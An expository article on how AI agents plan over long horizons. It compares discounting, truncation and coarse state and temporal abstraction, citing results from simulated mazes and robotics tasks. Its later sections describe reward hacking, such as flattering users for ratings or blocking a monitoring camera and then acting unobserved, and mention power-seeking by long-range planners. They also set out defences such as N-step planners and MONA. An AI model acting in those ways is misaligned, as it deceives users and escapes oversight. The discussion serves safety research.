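# Coarse representation of distant futures in AI planning and its safety implications

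## How agents plan ahead, and three ways to give the future less attention

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out what a course of action would lead to before taking it. A program that runs a warehouse robot or a power station plans when it compares the likely results of several possible actions and picks the one with the best forecast. The computation needed grows quickly as a planner looks further ahead, because each action opens up several more and each of those can turn out in several ways. No practical planner can follow all the branches for long, so planners limit the computation they devote to the distant future. One common method is coarse representation, in which the planner uses a model of future states or actions that merges cases a finer model would keep apart.

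Whether AI agents should plan like this depends partly on efficiency and partly on safety. A coarse plan takes little compute and may be more reliable than a detailed one, but it will not show harms that depend on details the model leaves out. People can also easily confuse coarse representation with discounting later rewards or ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps, which are two other ways of giving the future less attention. The three methods can lead an agent to different actions in the same situation, and they fail for different reasons.

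### The basic decision model

Much technical work on planning agents uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the usual model. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a description of all the facts that affect what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This move is called a transition. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

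Immediate reward alone is a poor guide to choosing actions, because an action with a high immediate reward can lead to a state where later rewards are low. The value function accounts for these later rewards by giving the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards under a given policy. A good action is therefore one for which the immediate reward plus the value of the next state is high.

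To plan, the agent also needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a model needs to capture only the properties of a system that serve its purpose, such as the properties of the atmosphere that matter for weather forecasting. Most learned world models predict one step at a time, and the agent looks further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model. According to Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, agents typically do this only over a short period and use a value function for the rest. This is already a very coarse treatment of the far future, because the value function summarizes everything after the last predicted step in a single number.

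Some agents have no separate world model and learn only which actions work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy still contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. The guaranteed accuracy of the reconstruction rises with the number of sub-goals the agent can chain together. No such reconstruction is possible for an agent that optimises only the immediate outcome of its next action.

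The theorem does not establish that every competent long-range planner must have a detailed picture of remote dangers. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a finite range of goals, or one that sometimes fails, may never need to learn about rare transitions. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent damage.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

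An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps ahead it considers when it chooses an action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives the example of a dog, which will run to its owner for a reward a little later but presumably does not act for something months away. People do, for example when they work now for a holiday next year. An agent that looks only one step ahead is called greedy or myopic.

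Most reinforcement learning agents have no sharp limit of this kind. They use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. When γ is below 1, the sum of rewards stays finite even if the agent runs forever, and the agent has an incentive to reach its goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, while every reward counts in full at γ = 1, which is fine when the task has a known, finite length.

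A discount factor is hard to interpret by eye, and researchers often convert it into an effective horizon, the rough number of steps over which rewards still carry weight. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The discounted total is

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). An agent that counted 1/(1−γ) steps at full weight and nothing afterwards would reach the same total. This effective horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Murphy derives the same quantity by treating 1−γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step, in which case the agent can expect to last about 1/(1−γ) steps. The horizon's duration depends on the length of a step. A discount factor of 0.95 gives 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts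 ten times a second and nearly three weeks for a system that acts once a day.

The effective horizon is a rough measure, and treating it as a boundary leads to mistakes. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and more than a third of the total weight lies beyond that point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight, or log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps, more than four times the usual figure of 100.

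Small changes in γ can reverse a decision. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily. A far-sighted agent also goes left, because the later loss almost cancels the gain. An agent in between goes right and incurs the loss, so lengthening a very short horizon can make an agent's choices worse before it makes them better.

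The best effective horizon also depends on the task. When Samiei and colleagues had agents collect rewards on a grid, the best horizon was about 16 steps if the rewards were close together and about 32 if they were spread out.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps the sum finite. Only the interest rate interpretation involves preferring earlier rewards for their own sake. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with models learned from limited data, separates the discount factor that defines how good an outcome really is from a lower one that the agent uses while planning, which limits the effect of errors in its model. A low γ inside a planner is therefore weak evidence that its designers wanted it to value the future less.

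### Truncation

Truncation means ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues describe two versions. An agent with a known deadline can count down, planning for ten steps, then nine, then eight. An agent with no deadline can use receding-horizon control, looking the same number of steps ahead each time it acts, so its planning window moves forward. An event outside the window, however large, does not affect the agent's choices until the window reaches it.

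Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which an agent in the same environment chooses a different action under each of three ways of valuing future rewards. The agent has three possible first actions, each leading to a steady stream of rewards, and the streams with larger rewards start later. Looking five steps ahead, the agent scores the actions at 6, 0 and 0, and chooses the one whose rewards start soonest. With no cut-off and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the scores become 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so it chooses the middle option. If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, it chooses the stream that starts last and has the largest rewards.

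Engineers usually truncate planning to save computation, but some researchers propose truncation as a safety measure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that continues to act indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. Such an agent will never start a project to build new capabilities if the project takes more than N steps to pay off. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents on the reward for only a single step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. They observe that one-step optimisation is equivalent both to γ = 0 and to an effective horizon of 1. Discounting and truncation coincide exactly only in this case, because any higher γ leaves some weight on every later step, while truncation leaves none past the cut-off.

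### Coarse representation

An agent can also look any distance ahead, give each reward full weight, and still predict the distant future in less detail. The two main ways to do this are state abstraction and temporal abstraction. State abstraction groups states that differ only in facts the planner treats as irrelevant. Temporal abstraction treats many small actions in a row as one large step.

Planning a drive can involve both kinds of abstraction. Someone planning a long journey first chooses which cities to pass through, then which roads to take between them, and picks a lane only when a junction is near. Huang and colleagues use a trip to a grocery store to explain why the two kinds go together. If the unit of the plan is "drive to the store", the driver needs to know only roughly where they are in the city, because the skill of driving there includes managing speed and lane. For a unit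 like "make a left turn", the driver needs to know their current lane, since the turn can fail from the wrong one. Longer steps can therefore allow coarser states, which Huang and colleagues also prove formally.

The standard formal tool for large steps is the option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option by where it can start, how it acts while it runs, and when it stops. For example, the option "drive to the next junction" can start wherever there is a road ahead, steers and brakes as traffic requires, and stops at the junction. A planner using options needs to predict where each one ends and how much reward it collects on the way, but can skip the individual movements. Klissarov and colleagues warn that such abstractions can obscure important details, and that a badly matched set of options can rule out the best course of action.

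A third way planners sometimes simplify is by dropping possible outcomes. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot moving along a pavement. The robot has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into the street if it moves fast and a 2 per cent chance if it moves slowly. A reduced model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action predicts no slide at either speed, so it gives the robot no reason to slow down.

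### One example, three mechanisms

The difference between discounting, truncation and coarseness is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine an agent that controls an industrial plant and must choose between two processes. Process A is the baseline and scores 0. Process B earns 1 immediately, but it contaminates the groundwater, and at step 500 the damage costs 1,000. The agent's reward counts that cost in full. With an accurate model, process B scores

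1 − 1,000 × γ⁵⁰⁰

At γ = 0.99, the discounted damage is about 6.6, which outweighs the gain, so the agent avoids B. At γ = 0.98, the discounted damage is about 0.04, so the agent picks B. The agent's choice changes at roughly γ = 0.986.

| How the agent treats the future | Score of process B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at full weight (γ = 1) | −999 | A |
| Discounting at γ = 0.99 | about −5.6 | A |
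| Discounting at γ = 0.98 | about 0.96 | B |
| Truncation at 100 steps | 1 | B |
| No groundwater variable in the model, any γ | 1 | B |

An agent that discounts at 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, yet it avoids the damage at step 500, because damage of 1,000 is still large enough after discounting to affect its choice. An agent that truncates at 100 steps picks B, and would do so even if the damage were a million. Describing both as agents with "a horizon of 100" omits whether they count damage beyond step 100, which determines their choices here.

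In the last row of the table, the agent values the future fully and may plan thousands of steps ahead, but its model contains no variable for groundwater. It therefore predicts no damage, and damage it does not predict cannot affect its choice, however heavily its reward function weights clean water. Raising γ would correct the agent that discounts at 0.98, and lengthening the window past step 500 would correct the truncated one, but neither change would correct the agent with the missing variable.

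The three failures would also look different to an engineer who inspected the plans. The discounting agent's forecast includes the contamination but gives it a small weight. The truncated agent's model could predict the contamination if someone ran it for longer. The agent without the variable cannot predict the contamination, so its plan looks harmless however long the forecast runs.

Coarseness does not always have this result. Suppose the planner moves in jumps of 50 steps and records the groundwater only as "clean" or "contaminated". Even in this crude model, the damage appears at the tenth jump and the agent still avoids B. The effect of discounting depends on the length of the delay, and the effect of truncation depends on which side of the cut-off an event falls. The effect of coarse representation depends on which distinctions the model keeps, which no single number like γ or N can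 describe.

### Four positions

Researchers draw different conclusions about how far ahead agents should plan, and in how much detail. One view is that coarse planning for the distant future is good engineering. Klissarov and colleagues argue that models of extended behaviours cover the same stretch of time in fewer predictions and so accumulate less error. A second view, which draws on proposals such as that of Farquhar and colleagues, is that agents are safer when they plan less far ahead or when training rewards them only for near-term results. A third is that coarse plans overlook remote harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) supports this view by tracing many side effects, meaning consequences not mentioned in an agent's stated objective, to models that cover only part of what the agent's actions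 can change. A fourth, which rests partly on mathematical theorems, is that long-range planners tend to seek power, because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any distant goal.

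## The case for planning the distant future in larger steps

Planning the distant future in coarse steps saves computation, but the stronger engineering argument is that it often produces better plans, even when computation is plentiful. A planner that works in small steps has far more sequences to search, and its prediction errors build up with each step. Eventually it cannot tell which of two distant situations is closer to its goal.

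### Why small steps fail over long distances

Suppose a robot can choose among four actions at each step and needs 20 steps to reach its goal. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. If the robot instead chooses among four skills that each last five steps, it needs only four skills in a row, and there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences to consider. However, the best of the 1.1 trillion sequences may not be among those 256.

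Sampling sequences at random does not avoid the problem. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) started with models that had learned to imitate agents walking between coloured locations. They then gave the models longer routes that visited the locations in new orders, and rewarded them only for completing a whole route. Choosing one small action at a time, the models completed a route by chance about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to make progress.

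Prediction errors also grow with the number of steps. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, use a standard bound on this growth. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies any error already in its input by at most L. After h steps the total error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.05, this limit is about 0.13 after 10 steps and about 26 after 100. A model whose steps were ten times as long could cover the same 100 small steps in 10 predictions, and its limit would be about 0.13 if ε and L did not change. A long step is usually harder to predict than a short one, so larger steps help only if the extra error in each prediction is smaller than the error the planner avoids by making fewer predictions.

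Many agents without a world model have a similar problem because they learn values by temporal-difference learning. They estimate a state's value from the next reward plus their current estimate for the next state, so an error in one estimate passes to the estimate for the state before it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, each with one correct action and one wrong action that sends the agent back to the start. They compared an agent that updated its values one step at a time with one that updated them across 64 steps, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step agent's performance fell sooner as the locks got longer. Both agents fitted their immediate learning targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and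 the errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

Park and colleagues then tried four hard simulated robotics tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. The agents learned offline, meaning from recorded data alone. None of the standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Using a network with 591 million parameters did not fix this. Methods that shortened the horizon did better. Their own method, SHARSA, chooses intermediate subgoals and updates values many steps at a time. It was the only method with non-trivial results on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four. Park and colleagues say that two-level planning reduces the build-up of error without removing it.

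Errors matter most when the planner compares plans that look almost equally good. Zhao and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a correct ranking. Suppose one plan actually ends closer to the goal than another by a margin m, and the predicted end points are wrong by at most ε₁ and ε₂. The planner will rank the two plans correctly if m is greater than ε₁ + ε₂. Over a long horizon, the errors grow and the margin can shrink.

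The margin shrinks partly because many world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers and measure progress as the distance between the current list and the goal's list. If the lists have 192 independent, standard normal entries, two unrelated states are about 19.6 units apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. The planner therefore computes nearly the same distance for all states that are far enough from the goal to be effectively unrelated to it. Discounting also shrinks the margin, and its effect can be calculated exactly.

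### The options framework

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options in 1999. In their notation, which Huang and colleagues restate, an option z has an initiation set I of states where it can start, a policy π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in state s, and a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option stops in state s.

An option can last a variable number of steps, written τ (tau). While it runs, the agent collects the discounted reward

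R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)

The value of a state under the best plan is then

V(s) = max over available options of the expected value of [ R + γ^τ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the state in which the option stops. The factor γ^τ gives the rest of the plan the same weight it would have had after τ single steps. At γ = 0.99, an option that lasts 50 steps multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.61, exactly as 50 separate actions would. A planner that follows this rule is therefore no more or less patient for taking larger steps.

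A single action is an option that lasts one step, so a planner can use small and large steps together. Large steps alone are sometimes not enough. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a trained door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. They also note that discovering useful skills takes data and computation, so it is worthwhile only if the agent uses the skills enough.

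### How long each step should be

Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the best step length depends on the distance to the goal. In their model the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. From d steps away, the value is

V(d) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, this value is about −63 from 100 steps away and −99.996 from 1,000 steps away, and it can never fall below −100. Moving to a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal improves the value by about 10.5 if the agent starts 100 steps away, but by only 0.0012 if it starts 1,000 steps away. A learned value function is rarely accurate enough to capture such a small difference, so the agent usually cannot tell that the subgoal is progress.

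The remedy is to treat k small steps as one large step, with a reward of −1 and a single discount γ for the whole group. The goal is then only d/k steps away. The gain in value from a subgoal Δ small steps closer, which researchers call its advantage, is

A = γ^((d−Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1 − γ)

Dutenhefner and colleagues call the first factor reachability. It measures how much of the signal survives discounting over the distance that remains after the subgoal, and it rises towards 1 as k grows. The second factor, resolution, measures how sharply steps of length k separate the current state from the subgoal. It falls towards 0 as k grows, because 25 small steps become a smaller fraction of one large step. The advantage therefore vanishes when steps are very small, because discounting wipes out the signal from a distant goal, and when they are very large, because the agent's position and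 the subgoal look the same.

The formula gives these advantages for a subgoal 25 steps closer at γ = 0.99:

| Distance to goal | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0012 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 steps | less than 10⁻⁴² | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The best of the three step lengths is 1 for the nearest goal, 10 for the middle one and 100 for the farthest. To find the exact optimum, Dutenhefner and colleagues set the derivative of the advantage with respect to k to zero. This gives

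k = −Δ log γ / log(d / (d − Δ))

When the subgoal is a small part of the whole distance, log(d / (d − Δ)) is close to Δ/d, and the formula simplifies to

k ≈ −d log γ

Here log is the natural logarithm. At γ = 0.99, −log γ is about 0.01, so the best step is about 1 per cent of the distance to the goal. If the goal is 100 small steps away, the best step is about 1 small step long; at 1,000 it is about 10, and at 10,000 about 100. In each case the goal is about 100 large steps away, which is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), so the rule makes each step just long enough to bring the goal within that horizon.

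The calculation applies the discount once per large step, whereas the standard rule for options would apply it k times, so longer steps also make this agent more patient. A higher γ would also make the agent more patient, but it may not replace coarse steps. At γ = 0.9999, the formula gives a best step of about 1 even for a goal 10,000 steps away, yet Dutenhefner and colleagues say that earlier researchers tried the equivalent change in γ alone and did not get the same gains. One possible reason is that a higher γ can restore the signal from a distant goal but does not shorten the chain of one-step updates. In Park and colleagues' combination-lock experiment, errors built up along that chain even without discounting.

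The formula is also an idealisation. It assumes the agent takes the shortest path, and it finds the step length with the largest signal without modelling how the estimation error might change with k. The longest episodes in the researchers' tests had 4,000 steps, so the figure for a goal 10,000 steps away is an extrapolation.

### Results in simulated mazes and workspaces

Dutenhefner and colleagues first checked whether the best step length grows with distance. They trained separate value functions for different step lengths, k, in simulated mazes, then measured how well each function ranked subgoals by progress towards the goal. In the simplest maze, the ranking at k = 1 was no better than chance for fairly distant goals, while k = 8 still gave a correlation of about 0.5 at twice that distance. The best k rose with distance in every maze they tested. It peaked at 3 for a four-legged robot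 and 13 for a humanoid, so a step length that suits one body may not suit another.

They then built GITA (Generalized Implicit Temporal Abstraction), an agent that does not commit to a single step length. Its value network takes the step length k as an input. For each subgoal in the recorded data, the network computes the advantage at k = 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21. The training procedure turns each advantage into a weight with an exponential function, and the average of these weights determines how strongly the agent learns to propose that subgoal. A step length that is too short or too long gives an advantage near zero and a neutral weight, so the step length with the clearest positive signal has the most influence, and the agent never has to estimate how far away the goal is.

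The main comparison was with two earlier methods, HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) and OTA (option-aware temporal abstraction). In HIQL, a high-level policy proposes a subgoal and a low-level policy moves towards it, but HIQL still learns values one small step at a time. OTA adds larger steps to HIQL's value learning, with one fixed k that engineers tune for each environment. HIQL, OTA and GITA therefore differ mainly in how they compute values over long distances.

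The tests used 23 simulated tasks from OGBench, a public benchmark in which agents learn from recorded behaviour. In most tasks, a ball, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid had to cross a maze, and in the others a robot arm had to arrange objects. Some recordings contained long journeys, while others contained only short fragments that the agent had to combine. Each result is an average across five goals, with 50 attempts per goal, over eight training runs, or four when the agent saw only camera images.

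| Success rate (%) | HIQL | OTA | GITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 12 | 91 | 89 |
| Ant, giant maze, short fragments | 2 | 29 | 38 |
| Ant, large maze, exploratory recordings | 4 | 62 | 72 |
| Robot arm, one cube, no camera | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 34 | 52 | 60 |

GITA's average was 25 percentage points above HIQL's and 7 points above OTA's. Most of the improvement over HIQL therefore came from using larger steps, and a smaller part from combining several step lengths. Combining lengths still mattered in some tasks. In a separate set of results, success in the ant's exploratory task fell from 87 to 65 per cent when the researchers kept only the step length with the highest advantage for each subgoal.

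The robot arm results show that larger steps do not always help. When agents had direct access to the positions of objects, a non-hierarchical method called GCIQL succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts with one cube and 40 per cent with two, compared with 15 and 3 per cent for GITA. HIQL and OTA also did worse than GCIQL. Dutenhefner and colleagues describe these tasks as short and compositional, so there was less long-range signal for the larger steps to recover. They also cite the benchmark's explanation that irregular recordings made subgoals hard to predict.

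### Why larger steps allow coarser states

Huang and colleagues' proof that longer steps can allow coarser states is based on bisimulation, a way of deciding which states a planner can safely merge. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. When each step is a single action, few physical states are bisimilar, because even the bend of a robot's knee affects its next movement.

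Huang and colleagues replace single actions with options and call the result temporally abstract bisimulation. A planner can merge two situations if they meet three conditions:

- The same options are available in both.
- Each option has the same expected discounted reward in both.
- Each option has the same discounted probability of ending in any given group of situations.

The last condition uses the expected value of γ^τ, counting only the cases where the option ends in the group in question. It therefore accounts for how long the option takes as well as where it ends. If the agent discounts, a skill that reaches the door in 10 steps is not equivalent to one that takes 50. Huang and colleagues prove that the best plan in the merged model is also the best plan in the original one among all plans that use the given options, though a plan made of single actions might be better.

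Their theorem on composed skills explains why longer steps can allow more merging. The skill z₁z₂ runs z₁ until it stops and then runs z₂. The discounted probability that z₁z₂ ends in a group C is a sum over every group C′ where z₁ could stop. Each term is the discounted probability that z₁ ends in C′ times the discounted probability that z₂ then goes from C′ to C. The first factor depends only on the group in which the agent started, and the second only on C′, so the sum depends only on the starting group. The same reasoning works for the rewards, and z₁z₂ is available exactly where z₁ is.

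Any merging that is valid for the short skills is therefore also valid for chains of them, so the coarsest valid model for the chains is at least as coarse as the one for the short skills. It may be strictly coarser, because the planner no longer needs facts that matter only when one short skill hands over to the next, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem also does not cover longer skills that are not chains of the shorter ones. Merging is relative to a particular reward, so facts that the reward does not depend on can disappear from the model.

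To see whether learned skills behave this way, Huang and colleagues trained planners with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps in two simulated mazes. They limited the information in the planner's state by keeping each number in it between −1 and 1 and adding random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, each number can carry at most about 3.3 bits. When the state could hold plenty of information, planners with short and long skills succeeded about equally often. As the researchers tightened the limit, the planners with 5-step skills failed first and those with 20-step skills failed last.

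The researchers also tested what information the planner's states held about the simulated ant, by training a separate network to recover physical facts from them. With 20-step skills, the states carried about 56 bits, and the network explained 98 per cent of the variation in the ant's position. With 5-step skills, the states carried about 121 bits, but the network explained only 90 per cent. For the same amount of information, planners with longer skills kept more about position and less about the angles and speeds of the joints, whose effects fade before a long skill ends.

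This supports the claim that a smaller state is enough when the steps are larger, but it does not show that the method is the best planner. On six OGBench tasks, Huang and colleagues' planner, which does not learn a value function, had an average success rate of 60.0 per cent, against 71.3 per cent for HIQL. It beat another model-based planner in all five mazes where both had results, but the other planner won in four of the five when it also searched a graph of known places.

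### From a coarse route to precise actions

An agent still has to carry out a large step as specific movements, so practical planners combine a coarse model with a detailed one. Zhao and colleagues built such a planner, Dual-WM. Its low-level world model predicts short steps. Its high-level world model has a separately learned representation of states and predicts the results of macro-actions, each of which summarises several short steps.

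Dual-WM plans in three stages. It first searches for a sequence of macro-actions from the current state to the goal, which also gives it a series of subgoals. It then searches for detailed actions to reach each subgoal, using the low-level model to predict their results and the high-level representation to check whether those results match the subgoal. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops using the high-level model and plans detailed actions directly towards the goal. This last stage is necessary because two states can have the same high-level representation even when only one of them completes the task.

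Zhao and colleagues tested Dual-WM on five simulated tasks that agents had to perform from camera images, including crossing between rooms, pushing boxes in a puzzle and moving a cube. When the goal was 50 steps away, Dual-WM succeeded in 84.4 per cent of attempts, against 75.9 per cent for the best rival on each task. At 100 steps, it succeeded in 69.5 per cent, against 61.4 per cent. The strongest rival on three of the five tasks at 100 steps was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that chose the actions itself. Dual-WM's gains varied by task, and on the cube task at 100 steps it was only 1.5 percentage points ahead of the best rival.

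Zhao and colleagues ran Dual-WM's low-level model with and without the high-level one. This comparison is better evidence for coarse planning than the one with rival systems, which differ from Dual-WM in many other ways. At 100 steps, adding the high-level model raised success by 4 to 24 percentage points depending on the task, and by about 12 on average. It also saved time in the room-crossing task, where the full system succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts with 92 milliseconds of planning per step, while the low-level model alone succeeded in 84 per cent with 248 milliseconds.

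Larger steps were not enough without a suitable representation. When the researchers replaced the learned high-level states with a list of consecutive low-level states in the same room-crossing task, the planner's success at 100 steps fell from 93 to 41 per cent. The planner still had the same information and used the same three stages. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that step length and state detail should change together. However, Dual-WM uses a fixed length for its large steps, so it cannot follow the −d log γ rule by lengthening them for more distant goals.

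Park, Dutenhefner, Huang, Zhao and their colleagues report gains only in simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzles. An attempt in these tests succeeds if the agent reaches a specified goal, whatever else happens on the way. The results are good evidence that coarse plans help agents reach distant targets, but almost no evidence about harm that the score does not measure.

The idea of using more detail for the near future is older than these systems. Baum, Nicholson and Dix (2014), in *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning*, gave the example of a door, which matters to an agent about to walk through it and which a planner can ignore in places far from the door. Their planner gives each state a proximity score, which is high if the agent is likely to be there soon:

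proximity of s = (1 − g) × [ P₀(s) + g P₁(s) + g² P₂(s) + … ]

Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s after t steps, and g is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.95. The formula resembles discounting, but g controls how much detail the planner uses and is separate from the γ that weights rewards. The planner adds detail to states with high scores and can merge those with low scores. A distant state can therefore be detailed if the agent is very likely to pass through it, and a nearby one can stay coarse if the agent is unlikely to reach it.

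Baum and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with walls, doors and keys. In two of the problems, the agent had to pick up a key long before it reached the matching door. The planner found a successful plan in 7 of 20 runs when it added detail based on proximity alone, and in 15 of 20 when it also used a second rule that added detail according to the current plan. With only the second rule, it failed every time because it did not look far enough ahead to detect the need for a key. The saving was modest in the harder problem, where the combined method still used 46 per cent as many states as the full model. Baum and colleagues assume that the agent keeps improving its plan as it acts and that planning failures are generally not fatal.

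### Large steps that sequence models learn by themselves

In most of these systems, engineers design the agent to plan in large steps. Kobayashi and colleagues at Google found that large steps can also develop in a model trained only to predict one small action at a time. They trained sequence models, including a transformer (the type of network behind most large language models), on recordings of grid-world agents and a simulated ant visiting coloured locations. The recordings did not include the agents' goals.

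The researchers could nevertheless read the current subgoal from the transformer's internal activity with a linear classifier, whose confidence increased as the agent moved. They could also steer the models toward a chosen location by applying a linear change to the activity in the models' middle layers. Applying several such changes in the right order produced longer routes than any in the training data.

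They then added a second network, called a metacontroller, to find these changes without labels. Its switch determines whether to keep the current change or start a new one, so it acts as a learned version of an option's termination condition. After training, the switch was off most of the time and turned on almost exactly when the recorded agent moved to a new subgoal. This worked only when they kept the original model fixed while training the metacontroller. When they trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again.

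Reinforcement learning over these large steps solved the routes that the models had completed by chance about once in a million attempts. Every comparison method failed to learn within a million episodes. One of them used the same kind of metacontroller but forced it to choose a new change at every small step. This version often succeeded at first but improved little with training, which suggests that the length of the steps mattered as well as the skills themselves.

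Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and controlled. They also trained their models from scratch on movement data. The result therefore does not establish that language models plan the same way, but it does mean that a designer cannot assume an agent plans in small steps just because it produces its actions one at a time.

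## The case for limiting how far an agent plans

Planning in larger steps helps agents reach distant goals, but some safety researchers doubt that agents should pursue distant goals on their own. Designers rarely manage to specify exactly what they want, and a capable agent can exploit the difference between what they specified and what they meant. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish hacks that take one action from hacks that take several. A chatbot that flatters its user to get a good rating needs only one. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have recorded.

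The multi-step kind is harder to detect. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, early actions can make the evaluation of later ones unreliable, and a long sequence can lead to situations that nobody has examined. An agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to take the preparatory first step. Researchers have proposed applying such a limit to the agent's planning model, its training, and the kinds of agent the law allows developers to build.

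### A planning model that stops after N steps

The simplest version is the agent in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. Before each action, it uses its learned model of the environment to build a "planning world", a simulation of the next N steps. It works out the best plan for this simulation and carries out only the first action in the real world. Holtman calls the method counterfactual because the planning world deliberately differs from the real one by ending after N steps.

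Holtman expects limiting an agent's planning to N steps to help its human overseers. People who check the agent's actions need to consider only purposes that yield reward within N steps. Mistakes in the reward function about events in the far future have no immediate effect on safety. If people ever had to fight the agent, they could also exploit its inability to plan as far ahead as they can.

The protection this gives depends on how quickly an unwanted project can pay off. Suppose an agent acts once a day and N is 30. It will not build a factory that takes a year to repay its cost, but it will buy a machine that repays its cost in two weeks, and it can keep buying machines for years. Holtman supports the design with definitions and diagrams but no experiments, and does not treat it as sufficient. The learned model can be wrong, and an agent that explores at random can do damage by accident,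 so Holtman recommends several redundant safety mechanisms for any potentially powerful agent.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Holtman's design needs a separate planner whose planning limit, N, engineers can set. Language models have no such setting, and Kobayashi and colleagues showed in experiments that a model trained to predict single actions can group them into longer sequences by itself. Developers have more control over what these systems are rewarded for in training than over how far they plan. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from Farquhar and colleagues, applies the limit to the training rewards.

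Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to choose the action a that maximises

reward(s, a) + expected value of the next state

MONA trains the agent to maximise

reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Both formulas have one term for the present and one for the future. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the future term comes from rewards that the agent collects later, by whatever means. In MONA, it comes from an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model.

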